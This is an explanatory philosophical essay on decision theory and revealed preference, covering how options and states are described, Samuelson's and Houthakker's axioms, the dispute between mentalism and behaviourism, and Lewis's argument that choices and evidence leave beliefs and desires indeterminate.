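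Including too much in the description of an option can mislead an interpreter. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a shrub with blueberries on it but thinks they may be poisonous tutsan berries. If we describe her option as "eating a blueberry", the probability of poisoning given that option is close to 0, however worried she is. We would then expect her to eat one if she likes blueberries, and if she refused, we might conclude that she doesn't. "Eating a berry from this shrub" allows for the possibility that the berries are poisonous. "Eating something" is too vague, because she could also eat a cracker from her bag.

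David Lewis suggested in 1981 a definition of options that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. He defined someone's options as the most detailed propositions she can make true at will, as long as they form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every possible case. Schwarz argues in *What are our options? (again)* that in many situations nothing meets this definition. Suppose Bob is looking at a button that is a light switch, but he isn't certain that it is. He can make it true that he presses the button, and also that he presses a button that is a light switch, which is more detailed. But he can't make it true that he presses a button that isn't a light switch, so the most detailed propositions he can make true don't cover every case.

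He had earlier tried to repair the definition by excluding propositions that imply something outside the agent's control, such as the button being a light switch. He now thinks this isn't enough. The repaired definition still allows "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch", which Bob can make true by pressing it. That is a strange way to describe what Bob is doing if he has no idea what the button does.

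Even once we have found suitable descriptions, we can't skip the act functions and apply the theorem directly to the descriptions. Schwarz points out that most people have no stable preference between saying "yes" and saying "no", since they may say "yes" to a piece of cake and "no" to a saucer of mud. Similarly, whether Ada would rather take the thing on the left depends on what is there. Her choices between such descriptions would almost certainly break the axioms even if her desires never changed.

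### Dependency hypotheses

The procedure assumes that we already know the states. Lewis provided a way to define them. He took a state to be a proposition that specifies as fully as possible how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does now, and he called it a dependency hypothesis. If Ada cares only about which object she gets, and is sure about the banana, she has two to consider:

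| | If she takes the thing that looks like an apple | If she takes the banana |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | apple | banana |
| Hypothesis 2 | wax apple | banana |

In simple cases like this one, where chance plays no part, a dependency hypothesis assigns an outcome to every option, and an act function assigns an outcome to every state. It would be circular to define the states in terms of options and then define those same options as functions from states to outcomes.

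Schwarz avoids the circle by using the word "option" for two different things. Plain descriptions, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple", define the states. The agent's preferences, however, are about act functions, which we can now construct. If K(a) is the outcome that hypothesis K assigns to the act with description a, the act function for a is

f(K) = K(a), for every hypothesis K.

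For the thing that looks like an apple, this correctly gives an apple under hypothesis 1 and a wax apple under hypothesis 2. It also ensures that Ada can be certain what each option would lead to in each state, because the state includes that information.

Schwarz says the only problem left completely unresolved at this point is how to determine the outcomes. Lewis's definition refers to the things the agent cares about, so if Ada cares whether her friend gets the banana, each hypothesis has to specify what is left in the bowl. If she doesn't care, it can leave that out. An interpreter therefore has to know something about Ada's desires before writing down the states, but needs the states before using Savage's theorem to find those desires. The procedure also provides act functions only for things Ada can do, so it omits the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires her to rank.

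### When no description fits

Suppose Ada has a small credence that her arms have just become paralysed. In that state she can't take an apple, or even the thing that looks like an apple. Neither description is compatible with every state, so we can't complete the first step of the procedure.

We can't ignore the possibility of paralysis. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz observes that if raising his arms were one of his options, choosing it would rule out his being paralysed, so his wish not to be paralysed would count as a reason to raise them. Suppose paralysis would lower Ada's utility by 1,000 units, and her credence that she is paralysed given that she sits still is 0.01. The risk then lowers the expected utility of sitting still by 10. The risk doesn't affect "taking the thing that looks like an apple", because she can't do that if she is paralysed. If she sits still anyway, we would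 have to conclude that she strongly wants to avoid eating an apple, when she may just not be hungry.

It seems natural to say instead that she tries or decides to take the apple, since she might be able to do that even if she were paralysed. Schwarz thinks this is on the right track, but finds ordinary descriptions of decisions too coarse. He borrows Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. "Deciding to shoot at the target" covers all of them. We could distinguish them by the exact forces in the marksman's joints, but he doesn't know those. He could also be unsure whether he has made a decision, or whether he is able to make it.

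Schwarz's solution is to give up looking for a description. He starts with a robot that can send a command to its motors. The command normally moves it to the left, but the robot will stay where it is if there is a wall in the way, and has only an even chance of moving if the floor is slippery. In Schwarz's model, the robot has probabilities for a label that stands for the command without describing it. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to a clear path and a dry floor, 0.2 to a clear path and a slippery floor, and 0.1 to a wall. Its probability of moving left, given the label, should be

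0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The robot can learn such probabilities by sending the command and observing what happens. Schwarz suggests that people's decisions work similarly. Each decision Ada can make has its own label. The label doesn't describe anything, so it is compatible with every state, including paralysis. If she expects a certain decision to get her an apple when the apple is real, a wax apple when it is wax, and nothing when her arms don't work, those expectations give us the act function.

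He thinks this could fill a gap in revealed preference theory, which needs a way to turn concrete acts into act functions. But it relies on what the agent expects to follow from each decision, and an observer can't see that in her movements. Two people can reach for the same apple with the same movement, one sure that it is real and the other hoping to get a wax one for a still life. To know which act function each of them chose, an observer has to find out what they expected to happen.

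## Whether preferences are more than patterns of choice

Suppose an observer knows what Ada takes her options to be and what she would choose from them. The observer then knows her preferences if preferences are just patterns of choice, but has only evidence of them if they are states of mind that produce choices.

"Revealed preference theory" can be the name of a position on this question, but economists and philosophers also use it for other things. Beck distinguishes three:

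- a research programme that works out what we can derive from consistent choices
- a thesis about evidence, that economists should use only data on choices
- a thesis about what preferences are, that to say Ada prefers coffee to tea is just to describe a pattern in what she chooses.

The thesis that preferences are only patterns of choice is a narrow form of behaviourism, because it covers only the preferences in economic theories. An economist who accepts it can still say that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she likes red more. Mentalists hold that the preferences in economic theories are also states of mind.

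### The research programme

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure, so economists should use only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists in the 1930s still thought of these rankings as mental evaluations. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to do without these evaluations. He started from what consumers buy at given prices and incomes, and imposed a condition now known as the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this condition, if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the other when she can afford the first.

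Suppose Ada spends £10 a week on coffee and cake. In week 1, a coffee costs £2 and a cake £1, and she buys four coffees and two cakes. In week 2, a coffee costs £1 and a cake £2. The table shows two combinations she might buy that week.

| Purchase in week 2 | Its cost at week 1 prices | Cost of her week 1 purchase at week 2 prices | Does she satisfy the axiom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 coffees, 1 cake | £17 | £8 | yes |
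| 2 coffees, 4 cakes | £8 | £8 | no |

If she buys eight coffees and a cake when she could have afforded her earlier bundle, she counts as preferring the new one. She couldn't have afforded the new bundle in week 1, so her earlier purchase doesn't conflict with this preference. If she buys two coffees and four cakes, she could have afforded either bundle in either week, so she counts as preferring each bundle to the other.

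Samuelson's axiom didn't yield every restriction that utility theory places on demand. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap with a stronger axiom, which also rules out longer cycles, such as buying A when B was affordable, B when C was, and C when A was. A consumer who satisfies it buys as if she were maximising a utility function. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. If Ada bought eight coffees and a cake in week 2, one function that fits both weeks, for c coffees and k cakes, is

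U = the smaller of 2c + k and c + 2k + 2.

In week 1 she can afford only bundles for which 2c + k is at most 10. None of these has a utility above 10, and the one she buys has exactly 10. In week 2, c + 2k is at most 10, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 12, and she buys one with exactly 12.

Economists use functions like this to predict choices they haven't observed. If both goods cost £1 and Ada has £8, this one predicts that she will buy five coffees and three cakes. If we replace the 2 at the end of the formula with a 4, the function still fits both weeks but predicts six coffees and two cakes. We would need to observe more purchases to choose between the two functions.

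None of this mathematics depends on what preferences are. Guala notes in *Preferences* that some historians doubt whether Samuelson was ever a committed behaviourist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed his proposal to define preference by choice, but Thoma finds that the behavioural interpretation is still very popular among them.

### Reasons to stop at choices

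Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute to them the claims that only choices can test an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. If so, two accounts of Ada that agreed on everything she would choose would be the same theory, even if only one described her as hating rain.

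One attraction of the view that preferences are patterns of choice is that an economist who has found the pattern doesn't need a further inference that could go wrong. Beck replies that this is little help if those preferences can't explain or predict what the economist wanted them to.

Another attraction is that economists can leave the study of how people decide to psychologists. Economists don't have to wait for psychologists to agree, and their theories can apply to very different kinds of decision. Guala imagines that Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times, first on a gut feeling, then because he remembered being ill and decided against it, and finally out of habit. The refusals have different causes but form one pattern. Thoma adds that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably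 differs from ours.

The philosopher Christopher Clarke points out that "preference" is a technical term in economics. Economists can therefore define it by choice even if the everyday word means something else. This is a good defence of their usage, but they can't assume that preferences defined this way are what people ordinarily call wanting.

### Coffee, tea and everyday desires

Mentalists usually claim that their view explains behavior better. We ordinarily explain what people do by what they want and believe, and decision theory seems to do the same more precisely if its preferences are mental states. Thoma argues against this with her example of the morning she drank tea instead of coffee because of an important meeting.

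Suppose a woman drinks tea before a meeting. Her flatmate can explain this by her desire to stay calm, a general desire that is relevant to many drinks and many meetings. The preferences in decision theory are much more specific than everyday desires, because a consistent ranking of what she drinks has to include details like the meeting and how much milk is left.

Citing a preference for one specific option over another explains very little. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one mythical-creature card for another. If we learn only that she preferred the new card, with all its features, to the old one, we still don't know whether she liked the picture, needed the card to complete a set, or took it despite the picture because it would help her in a game. To find out, we would have to see which features recur in her choices, and we can do that whether or not we think of her preferences as mental.

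People also often choose without forming these specific preferences. On an ordinary morning, half asleep, Thoma thinks only of the taste of coffee, though she would have thought again if there had been a meeting. Her choices are consistent, intentional and even rational, although she never judged that coffee on a day with no meeting and plenty of milk was better than the alternatives. A mentalist who requires such a judgement can't apply decision theory to her. In 1973, Amartya Sen used a similar observation to object to the behavioural view. He doubted that members of his audience had compared every vacant chair before sitting down, yet on a behavioural view they would still have preferences among the chairs. Thoma thinks covering such choices is an advantage of the view.

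A mentalist could answer that preferences are a safer guide to desires than choices are, because people sometimes act against their preferences. Thoma replies that in those cases the preference wouldn't explain the choice. This is a good reply if we want to explain what someone did. But if we want to know what she wants, a choice that goes against her preference can still mislead us.

Beck objects that a preference needn't be a conscious judgement. It could be the whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on most days and tea before meetings. Thoma anticipates this suggestion and thinks it adds nothing, since we would only be saying that she chose coffee because of whatever makes her choose coffee. Beck accepts that this explains a single choice poorly, but thinks it is informative about many choices. If we observe her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always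 ranks coffee above tea summarizes the choices we have seen well, but it misdescribes the mechanism, which responds to meetings.

This example is a strong objection to identifying preferences with actual choices. It is a weaker objection to identifying them with dispositions to choose, because the agent is disposed to choose tea before a meeting even if she never has one, and the function gets that disposition wrong too.

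### Whether a pattern of choice can cause a choice

Economists often say that people buy something because they prefer it. But if preferring coffee is the same as choosing it, then saying that Ada chose coffee because she preferred it means that she chose it because she chose it, and no event can cause itself. The economist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference theory, accepts that preferences do not cause choices. On his view, someone's choosing one thing over another is our reason for saying that she prefers it.

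The argument is less simple if preferences are dispositions. Ada's disposition to choose coffee differs from her choosing it this morning, so it could perhaps help cause that choice. But citing the disposition to explain the choice may still be uninformative, like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to do so.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations don't have to cite causes. They can also show that something belongs to a pattern that unifies many facts. Thoma quotes a comparison from the economist I. M. D. Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain even though the map-maker used nothing but the terrain to draw it. In the same way, a utility function constructed from Ada's purchases can show how this week's coffee purchase fits with what she buys at other prices. Thoma considers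 this a thin kind of explanation, but doubts that a pattern of mental preferences would unify the facts any better. Unification may be enough for a study of demand, but it doesn't tell us what Ada wants, because we can describe the pattern in her purchases without knowing what produced it.

Beck focuses on attempts to show that behavioural preferences can be causes. Some rely on the interventionist account of causation, on which A causes B if changing A, and nothing else that affects B, would change B. Suppose Ada would choose coffee over tea. Offered two tickets, one for coffee if a coin lands heads and one for tea if it lands heads, she would also choose the coffee ticket. If she had chosen tea, it seems she would have chosen the tea ticket as well, so her choice of drink might count as a cause of her choice of ticket.

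Beck asks how we would carry out this change. If we only push Ada's hand towards the tea, whatever makes her like coffee is still there, so she will still take the coffee ticket. To change both choices, we have to change whatever in her produces both. But then we have changed an inner state, and a mentalist can say that state is her preference.

A behaviourist could say instead that context causes choice. Attributing a preference to someone then means saying what she would choose in each context, and her choice changes because the context does. Beck agrees that contexts affect choices, but objects that a context would have to include what people expect, which is already a fact about their minds. He uses an example from Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give any and regrets that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas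 fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute if he expected his neighbours to. A mentalist can easily explain why, since Tony's desire for a fair leads him both to regret its absence and to contribute when that would help. If preferences are only links between contexts and choices, it is harder to see why his regret should be relevant.

Vredenburgh's *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023) offers a more direct defence, based on Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which she calls cats and dogs, live on a grid. Each animal has a threshold, such as 40%. It stays put if at least 40% of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell that meets its threshold. Suppose the groups are about the same size and share one threshold. The animals end up in segregated neighbourhoods if the threshold is above one third,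 and in a random pattern if it is below.

A threshold is only a rule of behaviour, but changing it changes where the animals end up. If a cause is something on which an effect depends in this way, the thresholds help to cause the segregation. Vredenburgh argues that explanations of this kind can even be better than psychological ones when several psychological mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, when we can't separate the agents' preferences from their environment, or when the environment is itself an important cause.

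The model is a good reason to reject the claim that behavioural preferences can never explain anything. But it explains segregation without specifying why the animals move. A dog with a threshold of 40% might dislike cats, or might like cats but feel lonely without other dogs. Leaving this open makes the explanation more general, but it also means we can't learn from the threshold what the dog wants.

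### Choosing against what one wants

In 1977 Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing an option even though they believe another would be better for them. For example, someone might keep a promise she would rather break. If preferences are patterns of choice, she prefers to keep it, and this view cannot represent the conflict between what she chose and what she would rather do.

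Dietrich and List discuss a later example of Sen's, about a guest at a dinner party. At home he chooses larger apples over smaller ones. At the party, offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he politely takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one.

| Apples on offer | What he takes |
|---|---|
| large, medium, small | medium |
| medium, small | small |

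No strict ranking of the apples fits both choices, because he takes the medium apple over the small one in the first case and the small one over the medium one in the second. A ranking can fit both if we count taking the largest apple left as a different option from taking an apple of the same size when there is a larger one. But Dietrich and List point out that several explanations fit his choices. He might himself care whether he takes the largest apple left, follow a rule of politeness, or want the other guests to approve of him. They think there can be a fact about which explanation is correct, since his truthful answer if we asked him would depend on it. The explanations may also imply different choices in situations we haven't observed. For example, if he only wants approval, he might take the large apple when nobody is looking.

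Whether the guest chooses against his preference depends on what we mean by "preference". Hausman defines a preference as a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. On that definition, the guest prefers the medium apple even though he still wants the large one. Choice and preference remain connected, but we can no longer assume that he most wants what he prefers.

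Choices and preferences can come apart for another reason too, as Schwarz, in *Three kinds of preference*, shows. Suppose Ada has to choose A, B or C, and a very reliable predictor has already guessed which. Her utilities, in an adapted version of his example, depend on the guess:

| | Predictor guessed A | Predictor guessed B | Predictor guessed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Choose B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
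| Choose C | 3 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose she begins with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the three guesses. B then has an expected utility of 7.6, compared with 5.3 for A and 6.9 for C, so she prefers B. But as she leans towards B, she becomes more confident that the predictor guessed B, and A starts to look better. If she leans towards C, she has a reason to switch to B. Only A still looks best once she expects to choose it, so she ends up choosing A. Her choice reveals how she ranks the options after deliberation has changed her beliefs, not the preference she started with.

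### Preferences as inner states with a certain role

Functionalists identify mental states by what they do. Dietrich and List apply this idea to economics. They hold that beliefs represent the world to an agent and preferences motivate her to act, and that a state's playing one of these roles is at least a sign that it is mental. Their argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decision-making are committed to something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs.
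2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever the best theories are committed to as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List conclude that we should treat preferences and beliefs as real mental states, much as physicists treat electrons as real although nobody can observe them directly. Choices are then evidence of preferences, not the preferences themselves, just as pots and pans are evidence archaeologists use to learn how people lived. An economist can therefore use only data on choices and still be a mentalist. But Dietrich and List see no reason to use only choice data, because sciences often find new kinds of evidence, and what people say about their reasons could help to identify their preferences.

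A behaviourist is most likely to resist the first premise. Economic theories contain preference relations and utility functions, but a mathematical relation doesn't motivate anyone. The two sides disagree about whether Ada has a state that corresponds to this relation and moves her to act. The success of the theories is some evidence that she does, though, as we have seen, the same function can summarise choices with different causes.

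Beck points out that functionalism has most of the advantages that made the behavioural view attractive. A functionalist can say that Tony dislikes pepperoni pizza without knowing how his brain produces his refusals, and can leave that question to psychologists or neuroscientists. The main disadvantage is that her claims about preferences are less secure, because she has to infer the inner state from the choices.

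### Neither behaviour nor mind

Guala rejects both the view that preferences are just patterns of behaviour and the view that they are always mental. He describes them as dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. On this account, beliefs matter as well as behaviour, and what underlies the disposition may not be psychological.

He compares someone choosing a car with a committee choosing whom to hire. The buyer ranks cars X, Y and Z by comfort, speed and price. To save effort, she compares two cars at a time and picks the one that wins on more features. The committee has three members, who vote on two candidates at a time. We can use the same table for both, with X, Y and Z standing for the candidates in the committee's case:

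| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, or the first member's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Speed, or the second member's ranking | Z | X | Y |
| Price, or the third member's ranking | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a buyer compares options by counting the features on which each is better, and a committee compares them by majority vote. Both can end up with the same circular preferences, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. We could help the buyer by getting her to weigh all the features together, but to help the committee we would have to change its voting rules. Guala concludes that "preference" is an abstract term like "force" in physics, and that different sciences have to find out what underlies preferences in people, committees, animals and robots.

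A functionalist could say that committees have minds too. Guala replies that this would be useful only if a single science of the mental could explain all these cases, which he thinks unlikely. He disagrees less with Dietrich and List about individual people, since he accepts that the causes of individuals' preferences are mainly psychological. Neither view implies that Ada's preferences are nothing more than her choices.

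### From preference to desire

If preferences are patterns of choice, Ada's choices trivially settle her preferences, once we have described her options correctly. But then the utility function from Savage's theorem only summarizes what she would choose. We need a separate argument to show that she wants to stay dry, or that she wants it as much as her utilities suggest.

In her account of explanation, Thoma interprets preferences, utilities and probabilities in decision theory as descriptions of choices. She then uses these descriptions to infer everyday desires, such as the desire to stay calm before a meeting, which she treats as causes of the choices. She therefore defends the behavioural view without defending the claim that choices constitute desires.

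If preferences are inner states that motivate Ada, they are closer to desires. But her choices then no longer determine them by definition and, as in the dinner guest example, several such states can explain the same choices.

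## Lewis's argument that choices and evidence leave desires open

David Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are inner states, and that a state counts as a desire for something because of its role in producing behaviour. In 1983 he argued that an agent's behaviour leaves open much of what she wants, even if we also know her evidence and what she would have done with different evidence.

### The roles of belief and desire

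Lewis took these roles from everyday psychology. Schwarz (2006) gives two examples in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*. Someone who wants mushroom soup and believes she can get it by ordering it will typically order it. Someone with working eyes who faces a herd of elephants will typically come to believe there are animals nearby. Lewis thought a systematic statement of such commonplaces would look a lot like decision theory together with a rule for learning from evidence. Elliott compares this theory to grammar, whose rules people follow without being able to state them.

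An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to physical states, such as states of the brain. It fits if those states cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the ways everyday psychology describes. Lewis looked at what a state typically does across people, so Ada can be in the state that typically makes people take an umbrella and still leave hers at home. He held that if several interpretations tie for best, it is indeterminate which is true.

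In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis uses a simplified model with two functions. C gives Ada's credences before she has had any evidence. V gives her basic values by assigning each possible world a number for how much she wants it to be the actual one. As evidence comes in, she changes her credences by conditionalisation, but her basic values stay the same. As in Jeffrey's theory, the value of an option is the credence-weighted average value of the worlds in which she takes it. C and V fit Ada if, whatever evidence she had received, she would choose an option with the highest value.

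An agent's evidence rules out some bad interpretations. Schwarz imagines that Mary orders mushroom soup. Her order alone is compatible with her wanting a saucer of mud and believing that ordering the soup will get her one. But then she sees the soup arrive, and people usually believe what they see. If she orders it again the next day, it is hard to maintain that she wants mud.

An interpreter could suppose instead that Mary wants mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and that she believes she has been getting it. Nothing she sees could correct this belief. If she says she wanted ordinary soup, the interpreter can suppose that by "ordinary soup" she means the kind that turns into a kangaroo. Lewis argues that interpretations like this are always available.

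### Moving credence and value between worlds

Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the agent has the same evidence in both and behaves the same way in both. We can sort all the worlds into groups of equivalent ones. With the details that Elliott and others have filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any option Ada could have is one she takes in all the worlds of a group or in none of them. Similarly, any evidence she could receive rules out a whole group or leaves all of it in.
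2. The value of an option therefore depends only on her total credence in each group and on the average value of each group.
3. When she learns something, she drops some groups. Within the groups that remain, her credences keep the same proportions.
4. Her basic values don't change, so the average value of each remaining group doesn't change either.
5. So if two pairs of functions agree on the total credence and average value of every group, they imply the same choices, whatever she learns.
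6. Many groups contain very different worlds, and we can redistribute credence and value among those worlds without changing the total or the average.

It follows that if one pair of functions fits Ada, many others fit her equally well.

Elliott illustrates the last step with a group of three worlds, and we can apply his numbers to a gift. Suppose Ada can give money to a hospital abroad and will never learn how it is used. Her credence that she will give it is 0.6. In the three worlds where she gives it, she sees and does the same things, but the hospital uses the money to treat a different number of patients in each.

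| | Few patients | Some patients | Many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, hopeful account | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Value, hopeful account | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Credence, pessimistic account | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Value, pessimistic account | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The total credence is 0.6 on both accounts. The average value of giving the money is also the same:

- hopeful: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7
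- pessimistic: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7

If keeping the money has a value of 6, Ada gives it away on both accounts, but they differ about what she wants. On the hopeful account, she wants the hospital to treat as many people as possible. On the pessimistic account, she is certain that the hospital won't treat many people, which is the result she would like least.

### Emeralds that nobody observes

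Schwarz applies the argument to beliefs about emeralds. Everything Ada does and sees is compatible both with unobserved emeralds being green and with their being blue, so every group contains worlds of both kinds. In each group, we pick one world where unobserved emeralds are blue, give it the group's entire credence and average value, and give every other world a credence of 0. Each group's total credence and average value stay the same, so the new functions still fit all of Ada's choices, but they represent her as certain that unobserved emeralds are blue. If we pick green worlds instead, the functions fit the same choices and represent her as certain that unobserved emeralds are green.

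Some redistributions would matter less. Robert Stalnaker defended underdetermination using worlds that differ only in which of two individuals is which, as if Alice and Bob had traded places and nothing else had changed. Schwarz replies that, on one useful notion of belief and desire, our beliefs and desires don't distinguish between such worlds. But being certain that unobserved emeralds are green is clearly a different attitude from being certain that they are blue.

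Robert Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops the argument on a larger scale. In his example, Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that they fly up within his reach. The sensible explanation is that Karl wants to be rich and thinks he lives in an ordinary world. But his action also fits a belief that the world is normal only in a bubble around him, with a void beyond, and a desire to be rich in a world like that.

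The size of the bubble depends on what we count as evidence and action. If Karl's evidence is only a pattern of colours and shapes, the bubble ends at his own mind. If he sees the stars themselves when he looks up, the bubble reaches as far as the stars, but it still has a limit. Williams thinks it would be astonishing if nothing settled whether Karl was thinking about the early universe or only about a bubble that looks as if it had such a history.

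Schwarz, in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, suggests that when several credence functions fit someone equally well, we should represent her beliefs by the whole set, because any single function would make them look more precise than they are. If choices and evidence were the only relevant facts, Ada's set would include functions that give full credence to unobserved emeralds being green and others that give full credence to their being blue. She would then have no definite opinion about their colour. This wouldn't make her hesitate, since all the functions in the set lead to the same choices.

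### Bets on what nobody observes

Savage's theorem seems to conflict with this result. His ranking of act functions includes a bet that pays a prize if unobserved emeralds are green, and another that pays if they are blue. If Ada prefers the bet on green, she must think green more likely. Schwarz points out that Savage's acts also divide the groups. If a bet is guaranteed to pay only when unobserved emeralds are green, they can't be blue in a world where Ada takes the bet and wins. With enough such bets, each group might contain only one world, leaving nothing to redistribute.

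Schwarz considers Savage's conception of acts unrealistic, but he isn't sure that this resolves the problem. He thinks we might need only a few extra assumptions to show that bets reveal beliefs about unobserved emeralds. But someone has to find out the emeralds' colour to pay out on the bets, and then the emeralds are no longer unobserved.

We could imagine God offering Ada a choice between making the emeralds green and making them blue. Williams replies that Ada's immediate act is to tell God which she wants. That act is compatible with the emeralds being either colour, so the groups stay the same.

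### Causal decision theory

The second premise depends on Jeffrey's formula for the value of an option. Bolker showed that preferences already leave credences and values partly open in Jeffrey's theory, but Elliott's two sets of numbers aren't related by Bolker's transformation, so Lewis's argument adds a further kind of indeterminacy. The more serious concern is that the argument might not work with other formulas. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, in which an agent evaluates every act using the same credences about how things depend on her acts.

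Williams shows that Lewis's argument, as it stands, fails in causal decision theory. In his example, a politician deciding whether to announce a tax has a very small credence that there is hellfire beyond the bubble. The table changes one of Williams's values so that the choice changes as well as the numbers.

| | Normal everywhere | Hellfire outside the bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the tax | credence 0.49, value 10 | credence 0.01, value −100 |
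| Say nothing | credence 0.49, value 0 | credence 0.01, value −80 |

The politician's credence is 0.98 that things are normal and 0.02 that there is hellfire. The causal values are

- announce: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8
- say nothing: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−80) = −1.6

The two worlds in the top row contain the same evidence and behaviour, so Lewis would let us exchange their credences and values. By Jeffrey's formula, announcing is still worth 7.8. But the exchange raises the politician's total credence in hellfire to 0.5, and in causal decision theory this also affects the value of saying nothing:

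- announce: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45
- say nothing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−80) = −40

The politician would now say nothing, so the new interpretation no longer fits the choice.

Williams repairs the argument by swapping all the credences and values in the hellfire column with those in the normal column. The values of the two acts are then 7.8 and −1.6 again. On this interpretation, the politician is almost certain that there is hellfire outside the bubble and is quite content with it. Williams proves that such a swap preserves every choice, including choices after new evidence, provided that both backgrounds are compatible with the same evidence and acts. We have less freedom than in Jeffrey's theory, because we can't rearrange the worlds separately for each act, but we still can't tell from the politician's choices which background the politician believes in.

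The assumption that Ada becomes certain of her evidence matters less. Suppose she sees some cloth in poor light, and her credence that it is green rises only to 0.9. Her new credences are a weighted average of those she would have if certain that the cloth was green and those she would have if certain that it wasn't. If two interpretations agree in both cases, they also agree on the average. Williams notes one possible exception. If experience could directly set someone's credence that she lives in a normal world, it would separate worlds that Lewis groups together. But we would need a theory of evidence to explain how it could do this.

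### Values that change

Lewis called his simplifications "dire", although he doubted that they affected his conclusion. Elliott points out that one of them, the assumption that basic values never change, is important to the argument. If these values sometimes changed at random, we could infer even less about an agent from her choices. But if they changed in a way that depended on her beliefs, two interpretations that fit equally well today could predict different choices later.

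Elliott gives the example of a man who will come to care more about his partner's welfare if and only if he is confident that their relationship is a loving one. A sensible interpretation attributes this confidence to him, while a perverse one has him becoming less confident the more time he spends with his partner. Even if both fit his early behavior, only the sensible one predicts that he will come to make more sacrifices for his partner. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to rule out most perverse interpretations.

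### Separate states for belief and desire

In the simplified model, we assign credences and values together to an agent's total physical state. But her credences might consist in one part of that state and her values in another. We could then also ask what she would do if she kept her credences but had different values.

This would distinguish the hopeful account of Ada from the pessimistic one. Elliott calculates what happens if we combine the credences from one account with the values from the other:

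- hopeful credences, pessimistic values: (0.1 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.6 = 6
- pessimistic credences, hopeful values: (0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 + 0 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.5

So the state that holds Ada's credences has different effects depending on which account is correct. If we knew what effects it would have when combined with other values, we might be able to tell which credences it contains.

This test doesn't work if one account is an exact rearrangement of the other. Suppose we exchange the world with few patients and the world with many:

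| | Few patients | Some patients | Many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, hopeful account | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Value, hopeful account | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Credence, reversed account | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value, reversed account | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The reversed account also gives a total credence of 0.6 and an average value of 7. Combining the hopeful credences with the reversed values gives an average of 5, as does combining the reversed credences with the hopeful values. More generally, any values paired with the hopeful credences give the same average as the rearranged values paired with the reversed credences. The inner states therefore play the same roles on both accounts, even if belief and desire have separate states.

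On the reversed account, Ada wants the hospital to treat few patients and thinks it probably will. More news might not help us decide between the accounts. Suppose a letter arrives saying that the hospital treated many patients. The letter is the same whether it is true or false, so a group can contain both worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false, and we can exchange these too. Ada is pleased on the hopeful account because she believes the letter, and on the reversed account because she thinks it is false, but she writes the same reply in both cases.

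### Charity and eligible contents

Lewis concluded that an interpretation must satisfy his principles of charity as well as fit Ada's choices and evidence. The beliefs and desires it assigns her have to be reasonable for someone with her history. Reasonable beliefs can be false, so charity doesn't mean making as many of her beliefs true as possible. If someone has been sending her forged letters from the hospital for years, a charitable interpreter will say that she believes them.

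Charity also limits which contents are eligible. It favours the belief that emeralds are green over the belief that they are grue, which here means green if observed and blue otherwise. It also favours a basic desire for a long life over Lewis's more complicated example, a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

Lewis illustrates this with a puzzle about arithmetic. Quaddition gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 if any of the numbers exceeds a certain limit. A pupil who has only worked with numbers within the limit has done nothing to show that she intends to add rather than quadd. Lewis argues that if both interpretations fit, she still intends to add, because addition is the more eligible content. She could intend to quadd only if she said or thought something that didn't fit the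 intention to add.

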